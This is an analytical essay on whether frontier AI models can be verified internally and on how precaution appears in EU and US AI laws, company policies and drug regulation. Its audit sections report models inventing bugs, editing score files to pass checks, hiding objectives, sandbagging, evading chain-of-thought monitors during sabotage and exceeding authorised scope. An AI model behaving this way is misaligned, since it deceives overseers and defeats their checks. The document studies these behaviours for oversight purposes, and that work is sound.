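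Gurnee and colleagues used a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words. It relies on the fact that a small change in a middle layer will change the model's final layer, from which it chooses its next word. The researchers calculated the size of this effect for each layer and averaged it over a thousand passages:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(middle).

Here *h*(middle) is the list of activations at a middle layer, and *h*(final) is the list at the last layer, for the same word or a later one. Multiplying a list of activations by *J* gives a ranked list of the words those activations make the model more likely to say, now or later. The averaging is meant to pick out what the model is generally ready to say, not just what it is about to say in one passage.

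In one demonstration, the researchers told the model to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while working out 3² − 2 in its head. The model wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones. To test for cause and effect, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the activity for "Soccer" with the activity for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

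The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once, and that people can report and reason with this part. The researchers argue that models have developed something similar. Its small size is more relevant to verification than the similarity itself. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. The rest may be largely grammar and bookkeeping, but the lens cannot read it.

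Outsiders can check some of this work because the method runs on any model with public weights. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. But outsiders cannot repeat the blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. For now, a regulator would have to rely on the company's account or insist on access.

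### Explaining one behaviour

Gurnee and colleagues also came close to a causal account of one change in a model's behaviour. They trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write reflections on honesty and other principles when somebody interrupted it partway through a task. They then tested it without interruptions. In each test, an agent had failed to find a software bug and made one up, and the model had to continue the task and report on its progress.

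The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training, on a scale from 0 for a full admission to 1 for an outright lie. The researchers then removed the activity for 176 words related to ethics and reflection. The trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the untrained model's score did not change. This is good evidence that most of the improvement came from that activity.

On another set of tests, which involved role-play with hidden instructions to deceive, the same kind of removal undid only part of the improvement. Training had lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the activity raised it to 0.23. The removal also made the untrained model worse. So an explanation that accounts for nearly all of an effect in one situation may account for much less of it in another, even when both involve honesty. An auditor trying to explain a model's honesty in general would need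 to study many more situations.

### Audits before release

Anthropic used the lens in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and Gurnee and colleagues describe cases from that audit. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a large piece of software, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug, before any word suggesting deception had appeared in its text. In another, the model had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed in the false figures.

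These examples are striking, but they would be more convincing if the lens had revealed something that nobody could otherwise see. An engineer who read the log would have noticed that the model had edited the score file. The lens adds useful evidence that the edit was not an innocent mistake, but it was not needed to discover the edit. The cases were also selected, so they do not show how often the word "fake" appears when a model is doing honest work, such as writing fake customer records to test a database. An auditor who wants to use the word as an alarm needs to know that rate.

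The researchers made such a comparison with models that other teams had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary programming requests, such as writing a function to check credit card numbers, and counted words like "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the lens output at the start of its answers. These words appeared often for the cheating model and almost never for a similar model without that training, so the lens picked up a tendency to misbehave even though the answers looked normal. Later safety training reduced the signal but did not remove it, and the retrained model still misbehaved on some programming tasks.

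### Finding a problem without being told what it is

The researchers knew that their models cheated and which words to count, but an auditor of a new model doesn't have this information. To recreate the auditor's situation, some researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask other people to find it without telling them what it is.

In a 2025 experiment of this kind, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to believe that the systems scoring its answers had certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and to satisfy those biases while hiding that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of auditors found the hidden objective. It contrasts this with another experiment, in which auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. The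 first result is encouraging, but it comes from four teams auditing one model.

When Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to the same model, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of the list even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in the list for a comparable model without the hidden objective. Again, the researchers knew what to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice two words in a list of 25 that also contained "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

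*AuditBench* tests auditing methods on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues took an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy, including constant flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and a tendency to make up references. They made 56 models by combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to disclose it. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model with each set of tools.

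The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and the best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool, which needs no access to activations, removes the usual chat format, has a second AI model write many different openings for a text, and lets the model under investigation continue them.

Tools that read or change the activations did worse. On one of the easier groups of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the more effective training against confession, they made it slightly lower than with conversation alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average. Their one clear success was with a model biased against AI regulation, where they showed the agent features about government and regulation, and it found the bias in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. With prompting tools, the agent found it in 15 runs.

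Part of the problem was how the agent used the evidence. One model cheated on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, not the strongest model available, and human experts or a stronger agent might have done better with the same information. The researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

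The planted behaviours may also have been easier to find than natural ones. Researchers had added each behaviour through short, narrow training, which tends to leave clear traces in the activations. A bad tendency that developed gradually over months of training might leave more diffuse traces. So it is hard to tell whether audits of frontier models would succeed more or less often than these audits did.

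A simple calculation shows how much a clean audit should reassure a regulator. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous behaviour. An audit would find it 58% of the time if it were there, and would never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the behaviour is there anyway is

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 0.045,

or about 4.5%. The audit has cut her estimate by more than half, which is worth having. But if it finds such behaviours only 22% of the time, which was the average across tools for the hardest models in *AuditBench*, her estimate falls only from 10% to about 8%. Real audits also raise false alarms. *AuditBench* does not measure how many, because every model in it had something to find and the agent always had to guess.

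### Written reasoning as a partial window

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have staff or another AI model read it. This written reasoning, or chain of thought, is part of the model's output, so reading it is closer to behavioural testing than to internal verification. It is still very useful because it can contain information that the answer alone does not, such as the remark "this is clearly a test".

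A model's written text is only a partial record of what produced its answer. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then forced it to begin its reply with the option it had not preferred. In 88% of cases it went on to argue for that option without any visible objection, but a lens on its internal activity showed a strong "BUT" right after the forced choice.

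Developers have known for some time that they might lose the ability to monitor a model by reading its reasoning. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described this method as valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's "monitorability" had fallen compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's definition of the term as the extent to which the written reasoning contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Astra's reasoning contains less of this information, and the model is better at controlling what it writes. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's fuller report, which calls the decrease "substantial".

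OpenAI also tested Astra with instructions to avoid detection. The model could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI points out that it had asked for this behaviour, and that it found no sign of the model hiding coded messages in ordinary text. Both points are fair, but such tests are meant to show what a model could do if it had a reason to avoid detection.

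OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. If the monitors relied on the written reasoning, some of that drop could mean only that Astra's reasoning revealed less. Astra also respected security limits better in other OpenAI tests, so improved behaviour probably explains part of the drop. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, however, Astra completed unrequested attacks much more often than Sol, although greater skill may account for some of that difference. As written reasoning becomes less informative, outsiders will find it harder to tell which explanation is right.

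Astra's design may add to the difficulty. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses looped Transformers, which run activations through the same layers several times, so it can do more of its work before writing anything down. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the design and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping written reasoning readable.

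OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. The lens is one candidate, since it can show words that the model never writes, but Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that it would be enough. They found that models perform automatic, well-practised tasks largely outside the part that the lens can read, and misbehaviour that training had rewarded often enough might become automatic too. The lens can also miss ideas that have no single-word name, and some of its word lists make no sense.

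### Amodei's bet and Nanda's doubt

In 2025, Amodei bet that interpretability would become reliable within five to ten years. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that it will reliably find deception. Both think the research is worth doing, and they disagree mainly about how reliable it can become. A method that misses some deception would still be useful, but it would not be enough on its own to show that a model is not deceptive.

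The work published in 2026 gives Amodei some support. Researchers can now get a readable list of a model's unspoken words using very few resources, test whether those words affect its behaviour, and use the method in an audit before release. The blackmail experiment revealed a tendency that had not appeared in 180 ordinary runs. His bet also has until at least 2030 to come true. *AuditBench* appeared five months before the lens, so its poor results for internal tools do not apply directly to the newer method.

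Nanda's doubt has held up better on whether anyone can rule out deception, the question that matters most for a safety case. Even the researchers who built the lens decline to say that monitoring with it is sufficient. In *AuditBench*, an agent using the best tool still missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs, although every model had one and the agent had ten guesses.

A fairer test of Amodei's prediction would include models with nothing planted in them and ask auditors which models were clean. The auditors would have to be right about nearly all of them, including models whose bad tendencies had developed during ordinary training. Such a test is hard to design because researchers would first need another way to know which of those models were deceptive.

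## Precaution in current AI laws and company policies

Lawmakers have had no audit that reliably distinguishes a deceptive model from an honest one, and they have mostly tied their rules for frontier models to facts that are easier to check, such as the computing power used in training. Companies' own policies depend mainly on what a model can do in tests.

How precautionary a rule is depends on what triggers it, who has to show what, and what happens if nobody can settle the point.

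| Rule | Trigger | Who must show what | If the point stays unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Training that took more than 10²⁵ operations | The company, that its model poses no systemic risk | The model stays in the stricter class |
| EU Code of Practice | Membership of that class, for companies that signed | The company, that the risks are acceptable | The company should not go ahead |
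| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The company, how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk | The company may release the model |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a statement about the company itself | The company may release the model |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | The company may release the model |

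The European rules and California's SB 53 already apply, while the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the European, Californian and New York texts, a lack of internal verification has no legal consequence by itself. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* reproduces the official summary of the Illinois law, which mentions no such consequence either.

### The European presumption

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models and that can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In July 2025, every frontier model was above this threshold, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

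A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that companies have to reserve computing power long before they use it, so they usually know in advance that they will cross the threshold. Early notice is especially useful if the company plans to publish the weights.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company can contest the classification by submitting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments are insufficient, the Commission must reject them, and the model keeps its classification.

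This reverses the burden of proof, since the company loses if the Commission remains unsure. The classification restricts the company much less than a ban would, because the company can still release the model and only has to assess the risks, reduce them and report on them.

A company that understood its model perfectly would probably still find the presumption hard to rebut, because the class depends on capabilities, and proof that a very capable model had no tendency to deceive anyone would not change its capabilities. The most promising argument is that the model is weaker than its training suggests. A company could make that argument with ordinary test results if, for example, a model trained with a huge amount of computing power turned out to be good at translation and poor at everything else.

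The Commission can also put a model in the class on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, regardless of how much compute the model's training used. The company can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed, if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. An advance in interpretability might count as such a reason.

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model after release, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies do not need the Commission's approval before release, so a model can be on sale while officials are still assessing whether it is too dangerous to sell.

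### The Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can meet its duties under the EU AI Act for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

In a recital, the Code expressly recognises the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". The only specific conclusion it draws is that companies should take into account how quickly AI adoption and research are advancing when they identify risks. The recital does not mention holding a model back. A company should thus consider what its models may soon be able to do, and it has to estimate when it will have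 one more dangerous than any it has built so far.

The Code's rule on holding models back comes later and doesn't use the word "precaution", but it is much stronger. A company must define risk tiers for each major danger, mainly by what a model can do, and explain how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. Every company has to consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. The company will "only proceed" with developing, selling or using the model if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If it can't determine this, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary restrict or cancel the release.

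This comes close to "hold unless shown safe", but the company sets the tiers, does most of the assessment and makes the decision. Before the model goes on the market, the company must send the European AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. Outside evaluators must also test the model, with some exceptions. If the company looks for qualified evaluators and finds none, it can proceed without them, but it must count the missing tests as added uncertainty.

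The Code also requires a safety margin, much like the one toxicologists use. Its width has to reflect the ways an assessment could be wrong. Testers may not find everything the model can do, the model may improve after the assessment, or users may get around the safeguards. If a company's tests rated earlier models an average of 10 percentage points below what customers later achieved with them, a margin of 2 points for the next model would be hard to justify. The Code suggests using the accuracy of earlier assessments in this way, but it gives no figures, and a company with a short record will have to guess.

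### What the Code requires on internal mechanisms

The Code lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a possible source of systemic risk, in a group of 13 that also includes the number of users and the chance that somebody steals the model. Companies must consider these items when they identify risks, but none of the items requires a particular measure. A company could note that nobody can explain its model and still conclude, from tests and safeguards, that the risk is acceptable.

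The Code also allows lighter requirements for a model that is no more capable than an earlier "safe reference model" and differs from it in no way that should increase the risk. The company must have "sufficient visibility" into the earlier model's characteristics, and the Code assumes this for any model that the company built itself. That assumption is reasonable for the model's architecture and test scores, but the characteristics also include its propensities, which a developer may know much less about, as the blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed.

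Samwald and colleagues encourage companies to examine their models' internal mechanisms. Evaluation teams should get access to a model's activations where appropriate, and companies have to reduce the chance that a model deliberately does badly in tests. One suggested way to show that a test is sound is to use written reasoning that evaluators can read and that represents the model's "inner workings". A company would find it harder to show this for tests of GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's.

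The Code could make internal verification more common over time, because it requires methods that are at least "state of the art". If auditors begin to routinely use the Jacobian lens or something better, a company that tested its models only by talking to them would have trouble meeting that standard. The requirement would then become stricter as the science improved, without a legislature having to decide in advance which method was good enough.

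### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The American state laws rely on disclosure. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, contains the text of California's statute. Its central term is "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

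- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human supervision, it carries out a cyber attack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The figures make the harm threshold clearer than "serious or irreversible" does, but they can exclude large losses spread across many incidents. If a model helped 10,000 fraudsters steal $200,000 each, the $2 billion loss would count only if the thefts could be treated as one incident. The statute also doesn't require the harm to be irreversible, so an incident that caused a billion dollars' worth of damage would qualify even if a company repaired all of it.

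The word "foreseeable" excludes harms that nobody could have thought of, so the definition covers uncertainty better than ignorance. Another clause excludes information already available in a similar form outside AI models. This partly reflects the argument that a chatbot adds little if the instructions are already in a library. But a model that guides a novice through the work, corrects mistakes and answers questions offers more than the same facts in a book, and courts may have to decide whether that help is "substantially similar".

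A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, assesses models against them and applies safeguards. It must review those assessments when it decides whether to release a model. At or before release, it must also publish summaries of the risk assessments and their results, and say how much outsiders were involved. The statute sets no capability threshold of its own and no level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model. A developer with an inconclusive assessment could report that in its summary and release the model the same day, if its own framework allowed this.

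California law addresses deception by a model only after it happens. Developers must report within 15 days if a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers can report only the deception they discover, so a model that successfully deceived its developer would go unreported.

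The penalty under New York's RAISE Act is at most $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full duties, and a far smaller share for the largest. A fine this size may be enough to make a company publish a report, but it is unlikely to stop one from releasing a model it expects to earn billions.

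### How New York's law became milder

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 barred a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text replaces the original article and does not include this prohibition (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

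The amendment also changed the harm threshold. The earlier law counted 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended law uses California's definition, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. Covering smaller disasters can make the law seem more precautionary, but it now requires less of companies, which must describe the risk but don't have to withhold the model.

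The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their previous level, according to Morrison Foerster. They are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York is still stricter than California in some respects. Companies have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and describe their safety practices "in detail".

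A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a current disclosure statement with the state. The statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and people whom officials can contact. The requirement therefore resembles prior authorisation only in form, since a company could meet it without describing the model or testing it.

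### Audits in Illinois

Illinois adopted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, after the House passed it 110–0 and the Senate 52–5. The act's definition of catastrophic risk is "virtually identical" to those in the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Illinois's law differs from California's SB 53 mainly in requiring a yearly independent audit. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer if that is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, two years later than Illinois, to give what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow.

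The Illinois law requires less than the word "audit" may suggest. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, auditors check whether a company meets the requirements for its safety framework. In the experiments with planted behaviours, by contrast, auditors examined a model to find out what was wrong with it. The Illinois audits are closer to financial audits, in which accountants check whether the books follow the rules without judging the business itself. They are still useful because until now outsiders mostly had to take a company's word that it followed its own policy. But a company could pass even if its safety test was poor, as long as it carried out the test as promised.

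### The duty that SB 1047 would have imposed

California came closer to a strong rule in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from using a large model commercially or publicly, or making it available for such use, if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, according to Plural Policy's summary. Before training a model, developers would also have needed the ability to shut it down completely. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also lists requirements for annual audits and for reporting incidents within 72 hours.

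Earlier versions of the bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause critical harm. In August 2024 the legislature replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care". Lawyers treated the change as a concession to industry, and it matters even more for a model that nobody can explain. To give assurance about the outcome, a developer has to be able to vouch for the model, which is difficult without knowing how it works. The duty of care covers only the developer's conduct, so a developer that has run the best available tests and installed the best available safeguards has probably met it, even if it is still unsure about the model.

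The bill kept its ban on unreasonable risk. The state's Attorney General would have had to prove in court that a company had violated the ban, so the company would have won if the evidence was evenly balanced. Under a duty of assurance, evenly balanced evidence would have been a problem for the company.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He agreed, however, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He and the bill's supporters therefore both accepted at least the weak form of the precautionary principle,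 but they disagreed about what should trigger precautions and which precautions to take.

His first objection is reasonable, since computing power is only a rough guide to danger, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, still uses it, possibly because outsiders can check it. The statute directs California's Department of Technology, when it recommends new definitions, to prefer ones that people other than the developer can verify. The criterion "a model whose internal mechanisms nobody can verify" would be easy to apply because it currently describes every frontier model, but for the same reason it would not help a regulator choose among them.

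### Treating a threshold as reached because nobody can rule it out

Companies have gone further than the American states in one respect, by adopting a rule-out standard, under which they treat a model as having reached a capability threshold unless tests show that it has not.

Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it enables novices to complete at least half the steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure. In a trial, novices who use the model complete 40% of the steps, but the trial is so small that the true figure could be anywhere between 25% and 55%. A company with a rule-out standard will treat the model as above the threshold because the range includes 50%, while one that waits for proof of danger will treat it as below. If a larger trial narrowed the range to between 35% and 45%, the company with the rule-out standard could drop the extra safeguards. That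 company therefore has a reason to test more thoroughly, while a company that waits for proof has a reason to keep its trials small.

Anthropic took a precautionary approach when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. It therefore added filters to block help with such weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. It concluded that the model did not need the next level of safeguards, ASL-4.

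In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI rated the system's biological and chemical capability "High", which it defined as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and described the rating as a precaution.

Both companies took on the burden of proof, since any remaining doubt counted against their models. They still released the models, but added safeguards because of the doubt. Safeguards cost far less than cancelling a launch, and a company can more easily accept a strict evidence rule when the consequence is mild. The safeguards applied only to the danger that was in doubt, so most customers would hardly have noticed them.

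Both companies were unsure what their models could do and tried to find out with behavioural tests. Unexplained mechanisms matter here only indirectly. If researchers could read a model's knowledge of virology from its activations, they could rule out more capabilities and would not have to worry about a model deliberately doing badly on tests. In practice, a company can rule out that a weak model has reached a capability threshold even if nobody understands how the model works, so the rule-out standard does not block opaque models in general.

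### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

GPT-6 Astra is the most important case so far because OpenAI concluded before release that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level for cyber attack in the company's framework. According to Reuters, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The version for the general public refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

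The rule-out standard therefore mattered for 25 days. A company that waited for proof could have kept working under its ordinary controls throughout August with a model that was already at the Critical level. From September, OpenAI no longer needed precaution in Preston's sense, because the capability was established.

A company can place a model at "Critical", its highest level of danger, and start selling it two days later. OpenAI says the level describes what the model can do without restrictions, whereas the public gets a restricted version. That position is coherent, but it relies almost entirely on the filters and on keeping the model's weights secret. The UK AI Security Institute's test without filters gives some idea of what would happen if either failed.

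In September, however, OpenAI shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI could make this decision from the model's behaviour, without knowing why it overstepped its limits.

The companies thus took the stricter measure when they had stronger evidence. They had doubts about Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent and added safeguards. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after seeing it misbehave, which even the rule "release unless shown dangerous" would have required. The decision was costly and deserves credit, but OpenAI's inability to see inside the model was not the reason for it. If GPT-6.1 Astra had behaved perfectly in the tests because it recognised them, the same process might have allowed its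 release.

### Who holds the companies to their thresholds?

Companies can change the safety policies they set for themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge had been one of the strongest precautionary commitments in the industry, and critics could reasonably say that Anthropic dropped it as it was becoming harder to keep.

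Anthropic replies that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Even the Rio Declaration allows arguments about whether a measure works, since it requires measures to be cost-effective. Anthropic's argument has some force, because one company's pause prevents little harm if three rivals will release equally dangerous models within months. But each rival can say the same about the other three companies, so none of them ever has to stop. The argument supports a rule that binds all four companies more than it supports letting each one decide.

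In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework, allowing it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics saw this as inviting a race to the bottom. In the same document, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

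The new laws make some of these promises legally binding. A large developer in California must comply with the framework it publishes, and New York's Attorney General will be able to seek penalties from large developers that violate theirs. If a company's framework contains a rule-out standard, ignoring it could break the law. This makes published policies more credible, but it may also encourage companies to promise less, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

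The laws don't prevent a company from lowering its thresholds. In California and New York, it has to publish a material change within 30 days and justify it, but the statutes don't require the justification to be a good one. The European Code is stricter on paper, because an updated framework still has to be at least state of the art. But if most companies weakened their policies together, the state of the art might become a lower standard.

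### Proposals for stronger and weaker rules

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. For companies that already face audits in Illinois, it adds little beyond what the law will soon require, but it could extend audits to work that state laws do not cover.

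Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a review of models before release. The reviewers' powers could range from commenting, which would leave a company free to release a model they had doubts about, to refusing authorisation. If they could refuse, the effect of the review would depend largely on whether a model could be released when they disagreed, and they would often disagree about a model that nobody can explain.

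In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with extreme risks, published the strongest proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

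This resembles the prohibition in Stewart's scheme, but it is stricter. It applies to development, so a company could not build the system even for internal use. The standard of proof is agreement among scientists in general, so a developer that had convinced a regulator would still have to wait. The second condition would let the public refuse a system that every expert considered safe. Supporters can answer, in the spirit of Peel's criticism of *Telstra*, that people are entitled to refuse a change on this scale.

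The statement does not mention internal verification, but it is hard to see how scientists could reach a broad consensus on control without it, at least while models recognise when they are being tested. The rule would therefore probably ban this one class of system for as long as its internal mechanisms cannot be verified. It would not affect the release of today's models unless somebody argued that they already belonged to that class.

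Critics object that a ban of this kind might last forever, since a determined minority of experts could prevent a consensus. The word "broad" allows for some dissent, though the statement gives no figure. Enforcement looks harder, because officials would have to decide before a training run whether it might produce superintelligence, and developers cannot always predict what abilities a run will produce. Officials would probably use computing power as the test instead, since it can be measured in advance, and would have to set the limit low enough to cover methods that need less of it.

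## Medicines and aircraft software as comparisons

Governments do not generally keep a product off the market just because nobody can explain how it works. Doctors have treated bipolar disorder with lithium for decades without knowing how it steadies a patient's mood. Aircraft software seems to be an exception, since aviation authorities expect its developers to account for every line of code. The difference is due more to how much people in each field can learn from tests than to how much they value understanding.

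### A drug with no known mechanism

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved lithium as a treatment for mania in the 1970s. StatPearls' *Lithium Toxicity* (2024), a reference article for doctors, lists several proposed mechanisms, including a fall in the brain's supply of inositol, but describes the actual mechanism as poorly understood. The US drug label, reproduced in the DrugCentral database, gives the mechanism as unknown.

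American law requires companies to disclose when nobody knows how a drug works, but it doesn't stop them from selling it. For older drugs, a labelling rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires this statement on the label.

Doctors rely instead on limits on lithium's use. According to PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Lithium*, a copy of the prescribing information, the oral solution is for bipolar I disorder, with acute episodes treated from age seven. A harmful dose can be close to an effective one, so a clinic should start treatment only if it can measure lithium in the blood quickly. Although doctors don't know why lithium works, they know that the kidneys remove it from the body, so they can predict that a drug affecting the kidneys may raise its level.

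The evidence that a drug works comes from trials. Companies usually test a new drug on a few dozen people first, then on hundreds of patients, and finally on a larger group, often thousands. The later trials normally include a control group. Episodes of mania often end without treatment, so a doctor who gave lithium to 50 patients and saw 40 recover would not know how much the drug had helped. If she also gave a placebo to 50 others, chosen at random, and only 25 of them recovered, lithium probably helped. Random assignment tends to even out the differences between the groups, including differences nobody has thought of, so the comparison does not depend on a theory of how the drug works.

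A trial's result applies only to similar patients who take similar doses for a similar time. Trials also miss rare harms. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the rule of three excludes only rates above about one in a thousand. Companies therefore have to keep reporting serious side effects after a drug goes on sale, and the FDA can withdraw approval.

### What thalidomide changed

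Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The William S. Merrell Company wanted to sell it in the United States, where a 1938 law required companies to show that new drugs were safe. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

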